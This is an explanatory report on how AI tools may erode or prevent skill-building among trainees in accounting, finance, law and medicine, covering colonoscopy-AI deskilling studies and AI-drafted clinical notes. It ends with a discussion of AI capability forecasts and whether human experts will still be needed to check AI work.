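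The task was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how machines, buildings and other long-lasting property lose value. It is difficult because the rules for a company's accounts differ from the tax rules. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year, but deducts €25,000 for tax. Its accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years, along with the differences for every other asset. If she misses some, the accounts and tax returns no longer reconcile, and after several years the original error is hard to find.

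In 2008, AccComp bought software that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to write it off, and the software produced a finished tax report. The software made almost no mistakes. The accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked questions, at least one accountant copied the software's suggested answers into her reply.

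AccComp had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One employee attended outside courses and taught the material to the others. An accountant named Amy often stopped listening during these sessions because the software already handled the work they covered. Bainbridge had warned that people retain little of the theory they have no opportunity to use.

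The firm withdrew the software in 2015 to simplify its computer systems. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, and the employee who had attended the courses left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. Amy said the accountants had not known that the software recorded these differences, or that someone had to. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to correct the figures.

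The study includes examples of both deskilling and never-skilling. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years and had long experience with fixed assets, lost confidence in a task she had once done by hand. Amy and another accountant, Mary, joined around the time the software arrived. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the difficult ones, although they were responsible for many clients' records. In everyday work, the software hid the difference between them and Sue.

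The staff did regain the skill. They studied the law and the old software's manual, worked backwards from past reports to see how the software had calculated the figures, and attended training that was now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. Their managers still understood the task, and so did some employees of the software's maker. A whole profession might not have that help.

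The study covered one firm and one task, and it relied on people's memories instead of testing their skills. AccComp also had seven years of faster work, and the errors appeared only after it removed the software. A manager could reasonably accept some loss of skill in exchange for that speed if the software were certain to stay. That reasoning is weaker for generative AI. AccComp's software followed fixed rules and was almost always right, but a firm that uses a chatbot to answer tax questions needs someone who can spot wrong answers even while the chatbot is in use.

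### Financial analysts and their models

Investment banks have trained juniors much as law firms have. In 2019, according to a post on Silicon Continent, Goldman Sachs had thousands of analysts who built spreadsheet models, a smaller group of associates who refined the presentations, and a few managing directors who made the strategic decisions. In the same post, Garicano says AI research tools can now do routine work that used to take teams of junior analysts days.

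An analyst can learn a good deal by building a valuation model herself. A simple way to value a company is to divide next year's cash flow by the discount rate minus the cash flow's expected growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million and a discount rate of 9 percent, the company is worth about $167 million if growth is 3 percent and $200 million if it is 4 percent. An analyst who has built the spreadsheet and changed the numbers knows that one percentage point of growth, which nobody can predict exactly, adds a fifth to the value. An analyst who gets $200 million from an AI tool can read the growth assumption in the output, but she has less reason to ask what happens if it is wrong.

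Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that AI tools move difficult work out of the user's sight, to engineers, compliance staff and other specialists, rather than removing it, and that this hidden work sometimes fails in ways that only people who understand it can fix. At AccComp, for example, most of what the accountants needed to know had moved to the software's maker. In a bank, the specialists who test a valuation tool might learn why it goes wrong, while the analysts who use it every day do not.

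Hasan and colleagues also describe Debrief, a tool Morgan Stanley gives its financial advisers. After a client meeting, it summarizes the discussion, drafts a follow-up email and updates client records within seconds. This work used to take half an hour. Part of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the tool's success. Debrief saves the advisers' own time, so it does not show that juniors have lost work, but advisers who used to bring a junior along to take notes may stop doing so.

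### Graduate hiring

Garicano cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles in which hiring of new graduates fell by 25 percent, and New York Fed data in which unemployment had risen 30 percent among new graduates since the pandemic, compared with 18 percent among all workers. He calls this the weakest type of correlation and notes that firms were also correcting for over-hiring in 2021. Neither figure separates law, accounting and finance from other work.

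The 23-point gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in professional, information and financial services comes somewhat closer, but that group combines law and accounting firms with software companies. The gap gives reason to suspect that graduate hiring has weakened in these professions, but it doesn't measure the decline in any one of them. Hiring figures would also miss a case like AccComp, where accountants kept their jobs but software did the part of the work that Sue had learned from.

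### How the three fields compare

| | Law | Accounting | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon do errors surface? | Often within weeks in a lawsuit, perhaps years later in a contract | Within months if the tax office or a client notices a mismatch | Quickly for arithmetic, years later or never for a poor forecast |
| Who pays for training? | Clients, through hourly bills, or the firm if it charges a fixed fee | Mostly the employer, out of client fees | Mostly the bank, out of fees for deals and advice |
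| Does a licence require supervised practice? | Two years of work experience in England and Wales, none in most US states | Usually at least a year for US certified public accountants | No licence needed to value a company |

An associate who works on lawsuits may learn about her errors sooner than one who drafts contracts, even at the same firm with the same AI tools. In a lawsuit, the other side pays someone to find her mistakes, whereas no opponent is checking a contract for mistakes once both parties have signed it.

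Of the three professions, financial analysts probably get the worst feedback. If a company turns out to be worth half of what a junior analyst estimated, her model may have been wrong, or the economy may have changed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Kahneman and Klein's work suggests that people learn little from outcomes like these. She therefore depends more than junior lawyers and accountants do on a senior colleague who reviews her reasoning before the result is known, and the bank has to pay for that colleague's time.

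Accountants and English lawyers have a stronger formal safeguard because they must work under supervision before they qualify. However, the requirement is mainly for time served, like the 1,500-hour rule for pilots, so a trainee could meet it by approving AI drafts. Licensing bodies could require something more specific, such as a number of memos or tax reports that the trainee prepared without AI and a supervisor corrected. No licensing body can require this of a junior analyst at a bank, so whether she gets the practice depends on whether her employer thinks it is worth paying for.

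## What do medical trainees lose and gain from diagnostic AI and automatic note-taking?

Doctors learn a specialty in residency, which is paid, supervised work that follows medical school and usually lasts three to seven years in the United States. A first-year resident examines new patients, writes up her findings and proposes a diagnosis and treatment for a senior doctor to check. As she proves reliable, she makes more decisions alone and starts to supervise newer residents, a progression doctors call graded responsibility.

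A hospital can't abandon residency training as easily as a law firm can hire fewer associates. US states require at least a year of residency for a full licence, and specialty boards require the whole programme. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which approves US residency programmes, expects them to increase residents' responsibility step by step. But a hospital can meet these requirements while software marks abnormalities on the scans residents read and drafts their notes. Medicine is therefore a good field for studying whether trainees learn less when AI does part of their work but they keep their jobs.

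Residents now encounter AI mainly as diagnostic support, which marks findings or proposes diagnoses, and ambient documentation, which drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Researchers have begun to test how diagnostic support affects doctors' own skill, but they have hardly begun to test the effects of ambient documentation.

### Experienced doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Diagnostic AI draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious. The usual measure of doctors' performance is their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

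*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

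The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They had learned to find adenomas long before the software existed, so if AI caused the fall, it was deskilling, not never-skilling. The researchers suspect the doctors came to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen.

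However, the centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that fatigue or hurry alone might explain why doctors found fewer adenomas. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits.

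In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. She also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment.

The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, a lower rate than they had without AI before the software arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A heavier workload or different patients would explain low rates afterwards both with and without AI. So would careless looking, if it had spread to every colonoscopy and the software could not fully make up for it. The study can't separate these explanations.

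It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed the same, and the doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after it. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure those other tasks, so this is only a possibility. In a reply to this and other letters, the Polish team described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

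How much a loss of unaided skill matters also depends on how much the software helps. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they didn't. But her unit at Stanford found no significant difference in ordinary practice and stopped using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit if using AI made doctors worse at colonoscopies without it. Zhou replies that someone would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

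### Trainees who learned with the software

Two studies of less experienced doctors found no sign of harm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced and had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

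The inexperienced doctors found such growths in 31.9 percent of patients before they had AI, 39.5 percent while they used it, and 36.3 percent after the researchers removed it. But the three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, the rates in the first and last phases were almost the same. The six experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout.

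The trial therefore found neither a lasting gain nor a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. The Polish result may reflect a temporary habit, in which doctors who rely on AI some days look less carefully on the others but recover within weeks once it is gone.

The Norwegian result is weaker evidence about learning than it first appears. The trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, and the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first. If trainees would normally have improved in that time, AI could have held them back without causing a visible decline. But their detection rates may already have levelled off, since Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. Patients in the last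 phase were older than those in the first and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and the comparison between the phases did not adjust for these differences. Three of the seven doctors contributed so few colonoscopies that the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, came closer to testing never-skilling because some of the doctors they studied learned with AI. Three Polish doctors trained with AI and three without, each completing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training.

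The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the other doctors, and flat growths called sessile lesions in 12.5 percent, compared with 7.1 percent. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though inspection times were missing for 38 percent of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training. The eye-tracking experiment would suggest the opposite.

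These results are less precise than the 6,000 patients make them look, because only six doctors took part. The doctors also weren't randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. With that much variation, three people could easily outperform three others by five percentage points, whatever software they trained with. The study is still useful because it shows that doctors can train with diagnostic support and go on to perform well without it.

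Software that marks growths may be relatively safe for learners. It shows the trainee where to look while the growth is still on the screen, and she then examines it herself and usually gets a laboratory result. Kahneman and Klein consider such quick and specific feedback necessary for skilled intuition. She also still has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall, since the software can't mark a growth that never appears on the screen.

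However, a supervisor may find it harder to judge a trainee's skill from her results when she uses AI. Orzeszko and colleagues describe a study in which trainees with AI found adenomas in 38 percent of patients and experts in 40 percent.

### When the advice is wrong

AI can help doctors read images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening in 105,934 women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI group had no more cancers that came to light between screening rounds, and the total reading workload fell by 44 percent.

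These results are good for patients, and they would make it hard to justify keeping AI out of screening for the sake of training. But trainees probably learn what healthy tissue looks like by reading many normal scans. If hospitals use AI to cut the number of scans people read, they may have to set some scans aside for trainees.

Researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice to see how they respond. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Yao cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong advice than with no advice. Many of them did not monitor their own reasoning or the system closely enough.

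Experience did not reliably protect doctors in that research, so a beginner who accepts a wrong answer may be showing automation bias rather than a lack of training. The beginner is still worse off in one respect, because an experienced radiologist who follows bad advice has probably seen many similar cases that could help her recognize the mistake later. A resident may be seeing the condition for the first time, and if nobody tells her that the AI was wrong, she could remember its answer as the right one. That would be mis-skilling, but these experiments did not test what doctors remembered.

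Teaching doctors about AI may not protect them from its errors either. Sánchez describes a trial in which a language model's errors still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. He classes most of the evidence of harm as preliminary, because it comes from single studies or designs that can't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians evidently did not know when to accept its answers. A resident less sure of her own judgment might follow the model more often and score higher without being any better at diagnosis.

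Diagnostic AI might help trainees learn by disagreeing with them. Yao describes research by Abdel-Karim and colleagues in which physicians thought more critically when the system disagreed with their assessment, and less deeply when it agreed. Disagreement can only have this effect if the doctor has already reached a view. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting a system, treat its output as one piece of evidence and investigate any disagreement. He presents this as a framework, not as something that trials have shown to work.

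### What a resident does when she writes a note

After seeing a patient, a resident writes a note for the medical record. It usually covers why the patient came, what happened and when, the relevant history, the examination and test findings, what is probably wrong, and a plan. Other doctors and nurses rely on it to treat the patient.

Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that notes have always had a second use, developing the resident's reasoning. A patient may talk for twenty minutes, and the resident has to select the few details that matter. She puts events in order, which can show that one symptom began before its supposed cause. Then she has to commit in writing to a likely diagnosis and give her reasons. Her supervisor can read the note and see where her reasoning went wrong.

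Ambient documentation software selects and orders the details, then gives the resident a finished draft. Some products may also propose an assessment. She still has to check the draft, but she can do so by asking whether each sentence is true, which is a much narrower question than what is wrong with the patient. Raka and colleagues expect fluent drafts to encourage quick acceptance, and they note that people tend to remember what they write better than what they review, which is known as the generation effect.

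They also distinguish between finding errors in a draft note and judging its emphasis. Every statement in a note may be accurate even though the most important symptom appears in the last line or the order of events implies the wrong diagnosis. A resident can only notice this if she already knows what matters in such a case, and writing notes is one of the ways she was supposed to learn that.

### Time saved and errors made

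Hospitals have adopted automatic note-taking quickly, mainly because it saves doctors time. Raka and colleagues report that doctors in one US health system used it for more than 2.5 million consultations in a year. They also describe a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres. Those who adopted the software spent an average of 13 fewer minutes on electronic records per eight scheduled hours, but residents saved 94 minutes.

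The software also makes residents' work feel easier. In a pilot at Yale with 47 trainees, scores on a standard questionnaire about mental workload fell from 56.3 to 43.3 out of 100 after two months. Mental workload is related to burnout but distinct from it, so the drop alone does not show that fewer trainees burned out. The lower scores may mean that trainees did less tedious typing or that they did less of the thinking, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the two.

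In comparisons that Raka and colleagues cite, notes written by AI were more thorough and better organised than physicians' notes, but less accurate and less consistent. The most common fault in the AI notes was leaving something out. A systematic review found error rates above 50 percent in conversations, including those with several speakers. Most such figures come from tests of the software, not from notes that clinicians had corrected and signed, so they do not measure how many errors reach the medical record.

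Omissions are a particular problem for beginners. A resident can catch an invented drug by comparing the draft with the patient's prescriptions, but to catch a missing symptom, she has to remember that the patient mentioned it and know that it was important.

Raka and colleagues say that no study has tested whether trainees catch the errors in AI-written notes, whether the notes they sign are accurate, or whether they still develop the reasoning that writing notes used to build. The Yale team acknowledged the same gap. The argument that ambient documentation causes never-skilling is plausible, but no trial has shown it in medicine, so it rests on general research about memory and practice and on experiments in other fields, such as Shen and Tamkin's with programmers.

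### Are notes mostly paperwork?

Many doctors would say that a resident loses little by giving up note-writing. Much of a hospital note is drug lists, normal findings and details that hospitals need for billing or legal protection. Residents often copy these from earlier notes, which teaches them nothing. A resident who saves an hour and a half could spend it seeing patients, attending a teaching session or sleeping.

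This argument is good for large parts of the note. Copying a drug list, like formatting slides, involves no real decision. The argument is weaker for the assessment, where the resident has to say what she thinks is wrong and why. A programme could let software draft the routine parts and still have residents write the assessment themselves. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* calls this "centaur" practice, in which the person and the AI have separate tasks. In "cyborg" practice, they work on every task together. The division would not be perfect, since choosing what to include in the history is also part of diagnosis.

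The same paper argues that reviewing AI suggestions can teach clinicians, because they have to confirm or override each one and learn a little each time. This could work if they find out which suggestions were right.

It is also uncertain whether the saved time goes to patients or teaching, because the studies that Raka and colleagues describe measured how long doctors spent on records and how hard the work felt, not what they did instead. A hospital could let its residents keep the saved time or give them more patients. Seeing more patients could be good training, as long as the residents make the decisions and find out how the patients did.

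### One admission, with and without AI

An invented case shows how the two ways of working can teach different lessons. A 70-year-old man with long-standing heart failure comes to hospital short of breath, with swollen ankles. He says he felt much as usual until the day before. While the resident listens to his chest, the man's daughter mentions that he has hardly left his chair since he hurt his knee three weeks ago, and that his left calf is sore.

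A resident working without AI has to decide how to begin her note. Suppose a man with heart failure sat still for three weeks, developed a sore calf and then suddenly became breathless. Listing those events in order suggests a blood clot that has travelled from his leg to his lungs, whereas writing only that a man with heart failure has become breathless makes worsening heart failure the obvious diagnosis. She lists a clot as the most likely cause and heart failure as the alternative, and asks for a scan. Her supervisor can follow her reasoning from the note, and the scan shows within hours whether she was right.

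A resident who uses automatic note-taking has a tidy draft a few minutes after leaving the room. It begins with the heart failure, describes the breathlessness and swollen ankles, and omits the daughter's remark, made while her father was also talking. A diagnostic tool uses the draft and lists worsening heart failure first. The resident heard the remark, but she checks the draft sentence by sentence and everything in it is true, so she signs it and orders treatment for heart failure. Her supervisor sees a clear note with a sensible diagnosis and has no obvious reason to question it.

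If the patient gets worse and a scan the next day finds the clot, the trainee may correctly conclude that the software missed something. But she would be less likely to learn that she had heard the crucial detail herself and not recognised its importance.

AI could also have helped her. If she had written two lines about the likely diagnosis before opening the draft, and had put the clot first, the diagnostic tool's disagreement would have made her recheck the evidence. The draft might also have recorded something she had forgotten, such as the anti-inflammatory tablets the man was taking for his knee, which can make heart failure worse. A resident without AI does not always reason so well. At four in the morning she might copy the history from the man's last admission, when he did have heart failure, and miss the clot too.

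### Guidance for schools and supervisors

The 2025 *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Abdulnour and colleagues is about what a supervisor should do when a trainee has used AI. It treats each use as an opportunity to examine the trainee's reasoning, in a short conversation that the article calls DEFT-AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for medical teachers, lists the steps:

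- **Diagnosis:** ask what the trainee thought, and what she asked the AI.
- **Evidence:** ask what supports and contradicts the diagnosis, and whether she read the sources the AI cited.
- **Feedback:** have her consider where she and the AI disagreed, and who was right.
- **Teaching:** explain the medical point and the point about using AI together.
- **AI recommendation:** advise her on how to use AI from then on.

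In the invented case, the supervisor would ask the resident what she had thought before she opened the draft, and then which findings did not fit heart failure. To answer, she would have to reconsider the sudden onset and probably the sore calf, which is some of the reasoning that the draft let her skip. This takes no new equipment, but the supervisor needs time to talk. The article is a review, so it does not test whether residents taught this way become better at diagnosis.

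Supervisors may also know less about AI than their trainees. An article described in UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) acknowledges that many learners will have more experience with it and recommends that teachers learn alongside them. But a supervisor doesn't need to understand the software to ask why a patient became breathless so suddenly. According to Ochsner's slides, residents will use AI badly and in private if supervisors never show how they use it themselves.

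Raka and colleagues want medical schools to teach the checking of AI notes as a skill in its own right. They propose four abilities, which students would practise on simulated patients:

| Ability | What the trainee has to do | Suggested exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Find omissions, invented facts and statements credited to the wrong person | Correct a draft with planted errors |
| Clinical reconciliation | Judge whether an accurate draft stresses the right things | Reorder a draft and explain the changes |
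| Independent generation | Write a sound note alone | Write notes at regular intervals with the AI off |
| Trust calibration | Know when to use, edit or override a draft | Rate her confidence in a review, then see how many errors she caught |

The exercises are untested, but they would also provide the missing evidence. Teachers plant the errors, so they can count how many each student finds. They can't do this on a busy ward, where nobody knows what the correct note would have been. Researchers could use the counts to compare students who had learned with AI drafts and students who had not.

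Experts disagree about when trainees should start using AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access until they have shown basic competence. Raka and colleagues likewise want students to learn to write notes before they edit AI drafts. But Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving colonoscopy software to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they were the ones who found more growths with it.

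These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so none was a complete beginner when it began. They also still did most of the procedure themselves when using the software, whereas a drafted note can replace nearly all the writing. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the *New England Journal* article, adds that combining human and AI reasoning improves performance when clinicians' own skills are strong. This supports delaying AI for tasks in which it does the reasoning, but is a weaker reason to withhold software that only highlights areas on the screen.

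For doctors who already use AI, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with it switched off. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, so that hospitals can see whether doctors' unaided performance is declining. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov ask for similar sessions without AI for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's boxes instead of growths. They note that professional societies are writing guidelines based on scarce evidence. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published a curriculum for using AI safely. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

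Residency programmes have some guidance on ambient documentation too. Raka and colleagues describe a pilot in which 48 internal medicine residents used it to write nearly 1,000 notes over six months, or about 20 each. The doctors who ran the pilot proposed seven safeguards, matched to the abilities the accreditation council expects of residents, and warned that trainees could otherwise become "passive editors rather than active authors of care." The council does not require these safeguards.

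Medical schools are further behind. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues reviewed public information from the 25 US medical schools that receive the most federal research funding. Thirteen showed some interest in teaching about AI, but only two had added it to the core curriculum and two were running pilots. None of the courses they found explicitly covered automatic note-taking. Medical schools were also slow to adapt when hospitals introduced electronic records. Most restricted students' access and gave no formal training, and the American Medical Association later called for such training because new residents were arriving unprepared.

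## Will human experts still be needed to check AI when today's beginners are ready?

A US student who starts medical school in 2026 will finish residency between 2033 and 2037, depending on her specialty. A law student who starts the same year will graduate in 2029 and might make partner seven to ten years later, between 2036 and 2039. A programmer who starts her first job in 2026 might be a senior engineer between 2031 and 2034. The dates for law and software are rough, because employers award these titles at different stages and people often review others' work before they have them. All three could then work for another thirty years. Training them to check AI's work makes sense only if AI still needs human checking for much of that time.

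### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before an AI system fails half the time. The paper found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are shorter, such as the current doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months given in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

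In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

If the horizon started at 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach about 17,000 working years by May 2033. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 33 years, roughly one person's career. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because a three-month difference in doubling time changes the result 500-fold. But if anything like this trend continues, task length will not be a reason to keep people involved when today's medical students qualify.

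An AI system still fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, so a long horizon doesn't show that it can work unchecked. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. METR compares the horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, so the horizon is better evidence about AI doing a junior's tasks than about AI replacing the senior who reviews them. Most of the tasks come from software, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task, so the figures may not apply to law or medicine.

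AI does less well on real work than on METR's test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate at 4 hours. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure, which he adjusted for vague or impossible requests, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts predicted.

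However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, so they did better on these in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. Even if Naam's figure of 16 minutes doubled only every seven months, it would exceed half a year of work by late 2033, though AI would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

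Tests of judgment are more relevant to checking AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes some in its new METR results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. AI's judgment seems to be improving too, though METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

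### What forecasters expect

Some forecasters think AI will replace most experts before today's students finish training. Their main new evidence is a METR report on Anthropic from November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check these findings.

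In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the report by forecasting that AI able to replace a company's whole team of AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI that could replace the researchers will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent.

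Naam argues that forecasts like these greatly overestimate AI because they rely on benchmarks instead of real work. If he is right, professions could need human experts for much longer. If AI could not do all of a doctor's work until 2050, for instance, patients would still depend on human judgment for the first fifteen years, or about half, of the career of a doctor who qualified in 2035.

Past forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Members of the AI Futures Project overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress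 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later revised that estimate to about 75 percent.

Predicting when a profession can do without people is even harder. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. The unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). A student who started medical school that year and chose radiology would have qualified around 2025, when hospitals still employed radiologists to read scans.

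### How the need for human checkers could disappear

AI systems might eventually check one another better than people can. Forecasting is an early example of AI matching expert judgment. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time in September 2026. Some of the best forecasting systems use models from different companies, which research parts of a question and debate the answer.

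AI may not need an expert's tacit knowledge to replace her. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company argues that AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's because it lacks knowledge people get from living. But he now thinks this matters less than he once did, since AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Similarly, an AI reviewer might find a problem in a legal clause by comparing it with thousands of others, without an experienced lawyer's sense that something is odd.

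If AI made fewer mistakes than experts, a human check could make the result worse. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians who could consult it. Professions might then give up the old skill, as most people gave up mental arithmetic once they had calculators.

Current AI systems still make too many mistakes to work without human experts checking them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models have to find and use the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5 percent wrong at least once, so a bank that relied on its answers would need some way to find the mistakes.

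### Why people may still have to check

A second AI system adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 contracts and 50 contain a serious error. A reviewing system that catches 95 percent of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, would miss two or three. But if 20 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, at least 20 will get through. METR found a related pattern when it ran a GPT-5 agent repeatedly on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, so running it again would often repeat the failure. Models from different companies may share fewer errors, though they are trained on much of the same text.

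A human checker is useful only if she makes different mistakes from the AI. Someone who learned the work from AI output might share its errors, which is a reason to give future checkers some practice without AI.

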